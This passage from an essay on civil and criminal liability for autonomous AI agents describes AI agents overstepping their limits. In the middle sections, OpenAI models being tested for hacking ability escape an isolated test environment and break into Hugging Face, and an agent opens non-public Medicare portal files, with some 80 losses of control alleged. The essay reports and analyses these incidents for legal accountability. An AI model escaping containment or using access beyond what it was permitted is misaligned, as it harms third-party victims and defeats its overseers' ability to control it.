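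Custers and colleagues prefer to presume that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care, and to allow partial liability for partial responsibility. The heating contractor might then owe a tenth of the tenant's losses for not reporting the refused bookings. Custers and colleagues accept that this approach could discourage innovation and that courts would have to work out the details. The tenant could also be worse off than under the Directive, because if each party owes only its own share, she cannot recover the share of a party that goes bankrupt.

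A small software firm may be unable to pay $2 million, even if the law makes it liable. Compulsory insurance would protect the tenant if the firm couldn't pay. The UK already uses it for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. This works because cars are registered, insurers have a long record of accidents, and the vehicle's job is well defined. None of this is true of a general-purpose agent. If insurers refused to cover such agents, requiring insurance would effectively ban them.

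A compensation fund could pay when no insurer does. The Directive allows member states to set one up, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover damages from anyone. At the German hearing, a consumer federation suggested that, if experience shows a need for such a fund, it could be modelled on the one that protects travellers when a tour operator collapses.

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee went furthest when it suggested that AI systems and robots might one day have legal personality, as companies do. Custers and colleagues write that it was unclear which rights and duties this would involve, and that the idea never reached the Commission's agenda. The tenant would have a single defendant to sue, but an AI system owns nothing unless someone gives it money. If the housing company put $10,000 in its agent's name and the law let her sue only the agent,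 she could recover at most $10,000 and would bear nearly all of her loss herself. A law could require the owner to give the agent enough money or insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on the company without creating a new legal person.

If 1,000 landlords run copies of the same self-learning agent and each copy learns different things, it is unclear whether the copies are one legal person or 1,000. It is also unclear whether a copy whose memory has been wiped still owes the debts it had before.

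### Principle, proof or money

In principle, the law leaves no gap in responsibility for physical injuries. The tenant can recover damages from the housing company for failing to adopt an obvious rule, or from the software firm for a defective product. She does not have to show that anybody controlled the booking that harmed her, so neither claim depends on Matthias's premise that responsibility requires control over the machine's behaviour.

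Her main difficulty is proving what the agent had learned by the day it handled her request, because the evidence may exist only in a memory that has changed since. The Directive helps her against the manufacturer but not against the company that ran the agent, and the Commission withdrew the law that might have helped with claims of that kind. Companies could remove much of this difficulty cheaply by keeping dated copies of an agent's memory, though a company that expects to be sued may prefer not to have them. If she wins against a firm that has neither assets nor insurance, she may still not be paid.

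In principle, a gap remains for some other losses. If a deployer takes every precaution worth its cost and the product is not defective, the victims of the remaining accidents usually bear the loss, as people do when a careful driver injures them. Matthias's executive would probably recover nothing from the lift's manufacturer for his missed meeting, because negligence law in many countries also excludes most purely financial losses. The same would be true if the lift's program had never learned.

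## Criminal law when no person intended the act

A manufacturer may have to pay for an accident that nobody intended, but it is much harder to convict anyone of a crime for it. Prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most serious offences, that a person had a guilty state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. The table applies them to a manager at the housing company whose agent delayed a dangerous gas repair.

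| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person wants the harm to happen | The manager makes the agent delay the repair because she wants to injure the tenant |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that it will happen | She knows the flat is filling with carbon monoxide and leaves the booking as it is |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | A report tells her that gas faults now wait as long as dripping taps, and she changes nothing |
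| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | She never checks how long gas faults wait |

Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, so a company that merely fails Hand's test has not committed a crime. Few serious offences apart from homicide can rest on negligence. If a system learns something dangerous by itself, nobody intends the result, and nobody knows about it at first. Recklessness is therefore usually the most that a prosecutor could prove.

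### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that the models ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI intended them to stay inside an isolated test environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

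A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The date when people at OpenAI found out matters a great deal for criminal law.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | 20 July | August |
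| OpenAI disclosed it | 21 July, publicly | September, to the Australian government |

Both events could have happened without the models learning after release. According to Business Standard's unnamed sources, two of the three models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. A model with fixed weights can also find an unexpected way to reach its goal, so these cases test the law on unsupervised action in general.

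### The user and the engineer

If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a bank, the law is easy to apply, because the agent is only the criminal's tool. It is harder to apply when nobody asked for the crime. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) writes that no human at OpenAI directed or even suggested that its agents hack a victim.

Business Standard reports that OpenAI had instructed the models to carry out tens of thousands of automated actions, including "advanced exploitation", as part of the test. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at one person and kills someone else is still a murderer. His intention transfers because he was already trying to commit a crime. An engineer who tells an agent to attack the company's own test system has permission to do so, and has no criminal intention to transfer.

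The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires the access to be intentional or knowing. Johnson explains that prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". According to the dates above, nobody at OpenAI knew of either break-in while it was happening. What the company learned in August about the Medicare files could support a complaint that it waited too long to tell the Australian government, but it cannot show that anyone at the company intended the access in June.

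Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that this excuse should work only once. A company whose agents have already hacked someone can no longer claim it didn't know they might. This is persuasive if only the incidents the company knew about count. The Medicare access came before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until afterwards, so the access could not have served as a warning in July.

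Knowing that something will happen eventually is also different from knowing that it is happening. A firm with 1,000 delivery drivers can be practically certain that some of them will speed this year, but that doesn't make the firm guilty of every speeding offence. Kajunju's argument seems better suited to proving recklessness than knowledge. An exception is wilful blindness, which American courts treat as knowledge. If an executive strongly suspected that agents were breaking into other companies and switched off the logs to avoid finding out, she could not use her ignorance as a defence.

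### Recklessness in testing and release

Criminal law can trace responsibility for a harm back to an earlier reckless decision. Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk, so the decision to test or release a system can be a crime even if nobody foresaw the particular harm.

Whether a risk is substantial can depend on whether a court considers each act separately or the series as a whole. Suppose an engineer knows that each test run has a 0.1% chance of letting an agent reach the internet. One run might seem safe, but if she plans 200 runs and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A jury could reasonably call that risk substantial if it considers the whole series and she had also considered the risk across the series. The risk must also be unjustifiable. Measuring a model's hacking ability before release has an obvious benefit,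 but connecting the test to the internet would be much harder to justify if a disconnected test would have worked as well.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has alleged facts that come close to recklessness. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. The difference would affect the result of a criminal trial, because ignoring a sign requires that somebody saw and understood it, which could be reckless, while missing it is at most negligent.

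The claim that people cannot supervise these systems can also be used against the developer here. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Matthias used that point to excuse the operator. But a company that runs dangerous agents without other safeguards, knowing it cannot follow their actions, is aware of the risk. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. That would help OpenAI argue that it had not grossly departed from normal practice, but it would also make it harder for the company to deny that it knew of the danger.

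Even proof of recklessness would not convict anyone under the CFAA, because its offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access without permission. Recklessness would matter more if an agent killed someone, because it is usually enough for manslaughter. For example, a manager who read the report about gas faults and left the agent running could face that charge if the tenant died.

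### Corporate fault

Under American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, used this rule at the hearing. Johnson quotes him as saying that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the hack, they would read "like a criminal indictment".

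He is right about how serious the conduct was, but replacing the software with an employee adds the guilty knowledge that a prosecutor lacks. An employee who stole credentials would know what she was doing, and the law would attribute her knowledge to OpenAI. The law treats software only as an instrument, which has no such knowledge to attribute.

A prosecutor could instead try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up the knowledge of a bank's staff, so that the bank could not escape liability by keeping each employee's information separate. If one team at an AI company knew that the test environment was leaky and another knew that the agents attacked whatever they could reach, the company would count as knowing both. Courts are much more reluctant to combine intentions this way, since two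 employees' lawful intentions don't add up to a criminal one.

Australian law, which applies to the Medicare files, is broader. Its federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its corporate culture, for example by showing that the culture tolerated breaking the law in question, so they would not need to find a guilty executive. But they would still have to attribute the access itself to the company through an employee, agent or officer, and an AI agent is probably not an "agent" in that sense. A single intrusion that the company discovered two months later is also weak evidence of such a culture.

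### Offences of failing to prevent harm

Legislatures can avoid these problems by punishing organisations for lacking safeguards. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the United Kingdom commits an offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew about the fraud, but they must show that somebody committed it. Copying this offence for AI would therefore not help when no person has committed the underlying crime.

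Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer commits an offence if it exposes the public to health risks it could reasonably have avoided. The offence requires neither a guilty mind nor an injury, and the employer has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. A British housing company whose agent left gas faults unaddressed for nine days could be guilty before anyone fell ill. The law seems to fit self-learning systems well, because the offence lies in the lack of a limit or a check, not in what the system learned. However, it does not cover stolen data, and the usual punishment for a company is a fine.

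### What had followed by December 2026

Politicians and state officials reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack. A coalition of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama and California issued subpoenas. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". He then chaired the hearing where Ohm and Painter testified, which ended without agreement on what to do next.

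Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* on 13 October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges. The later actions against OpenAI were civil, and there appears to have been no charge or settlement by early December. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current law.

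Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents that Bonta mentions as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the court order and the loss of profits matter far more.

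Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and says the attack was entirely foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Florida's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that dozens of hacks took place "all without the Defendants' knowledge", as quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Both claims can be true, because a company can know that its safeguards are weak without knowing what its agents are doing. Either claim may help in a civil case, but if Florida made its allegation in a criminal case, it would practically concede that OpenAI did not intend the access.

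OpenAI has admitted what its agents did, but not that any person was reckless. Dickinson Wright quotes it as calling the Hugging Face attack the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified, and as blaming "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The extent of its admissions is disputed. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying an NBC News report, reports Bonta as saying that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. Pusateri answered that the company had been transparent, had published detailed reports and was being singled out.

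### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to fill the gap in the CFAA. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. It would make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards against it.

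The wording for operators is awkward because software can't be reckless in the legal sense of disregarding a risk it is aware of. Hawley's explanation in the *Washington Post* makes more sense. He wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

Under the test Hawley first described in his article, prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crime. The announced bill is stricter on developers because it adds companies that only had reason to know. That is a form of negligence, so someone could go to prison for a danger she had never noticed.

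Under the bill, developers would face criminal and civil liability. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Hawley said the bill would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The CFAA currently sets a maximum sentence of generally five years for a first offence of recklessly causing damage. It also lets victims who lose at least $5,000 bring their own lawsuits.

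A case like the Hugging Face attack would be much easier to prosecute under the bill. OpenAI was measuring the models' ability to hack, so it knew they might have it, and the trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The Medicare case would be less certain, because a prosecutor would have to show what OpenAI had reason to know about that agent in June. Neither case could be tried under the bill, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted.

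Hawley argues that the bill only applies the ordinary rule that whoever recklessly makes a dangerous product should answer for the damage. He also expects companies to train agents more carefully if they are liable for what the agents do. The second argument is plausible, but it supports civil liability at least as well, because a company responds to large damages whether or not it is convicted of a crime. Criminal law adds the threat of prison for individuals, which a company cannot bear for them even if it protects their salaries.

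Bailey doubts that changing the statute would help, partly because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral between technologies. After such a change, the makers of a self-spreading virus that accidentally escaped from a university laboratory would face the old test, while the makers of an AI agent that did the same damage would face a stricter one. President Trump has repeatedly opposed further AI regulation, arguing that it could slow American technology down.

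The bill also relies heavily on the word "reasonable". Many models can find security flaws, and Bonta has acknowledged that advanced ones can be legitimate tools for cyber defence. The developers of these models all have reason to know about this ability, so liability would depend mostly on their safeguards. Nobody has settled what those safeguards should be, so juries would have to decide after something had gone wrong. A standard set in advance, like the criteria in an FDA change control plan, would give companies fairer warning.

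Criminal liability might discourage openness too. A company that publishes every incident gives prosecutors evidence of what it knew. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces the advantage of staying ignorant, but a company could still be tempted to write less down. To counter this, Congress could require incident reports and restrict their use in prosecutions.

According to Dickinson Wright, the bill had not passed as of 9 November. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, though the senators could reintroduce it.

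### Danaher's retribution gap

Murphy's promise of prison time reflects a demand that the philosopher John Danaher predicted in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He starts from psychological evidence that when an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As machines do more, they will cause more of the harm. Machines are not suitable subjects for punishment, and Danaher thinks their makers and users often won't deserve it either. People will then want to punish someone even when there is no one it would be right to punish.

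Danaher gives two reasons for worrying about cases without a culprit. People may turn on a scapegoat who had little to do with the harm, and they may lose respect for a legal system that punishes nobody. The Uber safety driver was at most a partial scapegoat. But Danaher also sees an opportunity for those who think criminal justice relies too much on retribution, since such cases could push the law towards prevention and repair.

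His psychological premise has some support. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,559 people and found that they wanted to punish automated agents while denying that these agents had any mental states. They also did not believe that the punishment would deter anyone or satisfy the wish for retribution, which suggests that punishing the machine would not close the gap. The survey does not show how strong the wish to punish remains months later, after an investigation and an apology.

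One reply is that the gap will be smaller than Danaher expects because somebody will often have been reckless. If an OpenAI manager saw that agents were escaping before 11 July and let the test continue, she may deserve punishment and would not be a scapegoat. If nobody saw anything, Danaher's description fits. The public cannot yet tell which is true, so the investigation should come before anyone judges whether there is a gap.

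In *Debunking (the) Retribution Gap*, Steven Kraaijeveld (2020) accepts that people will feel the urge to punish, but denies that this urge justifies punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares the urge to an implicit bias, which people should learn to control. His argument draws on a general suspicion of such intuitions, which a convinced retributivist will not share. But a retributivist can reach the same conclusion in these cases without his argument, because retributivism forbids punishing people who don't deserve it.

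Punishing the company is a compromise. A conviction publicly condemns what happened without requiring the court to pick an employee to punish for it. However, the fine falls on shareholders, and perhaps on staff who had no say, so it may look like another way of punishing the wrong people. An offence of failing to prevent harm partly avoids this, because the company is guilty of its own failure. The sentence should match how badly the company neglected its safeguards, which in some cases will mean a far lighter punishment than the victims of a serious attack think is deserved.
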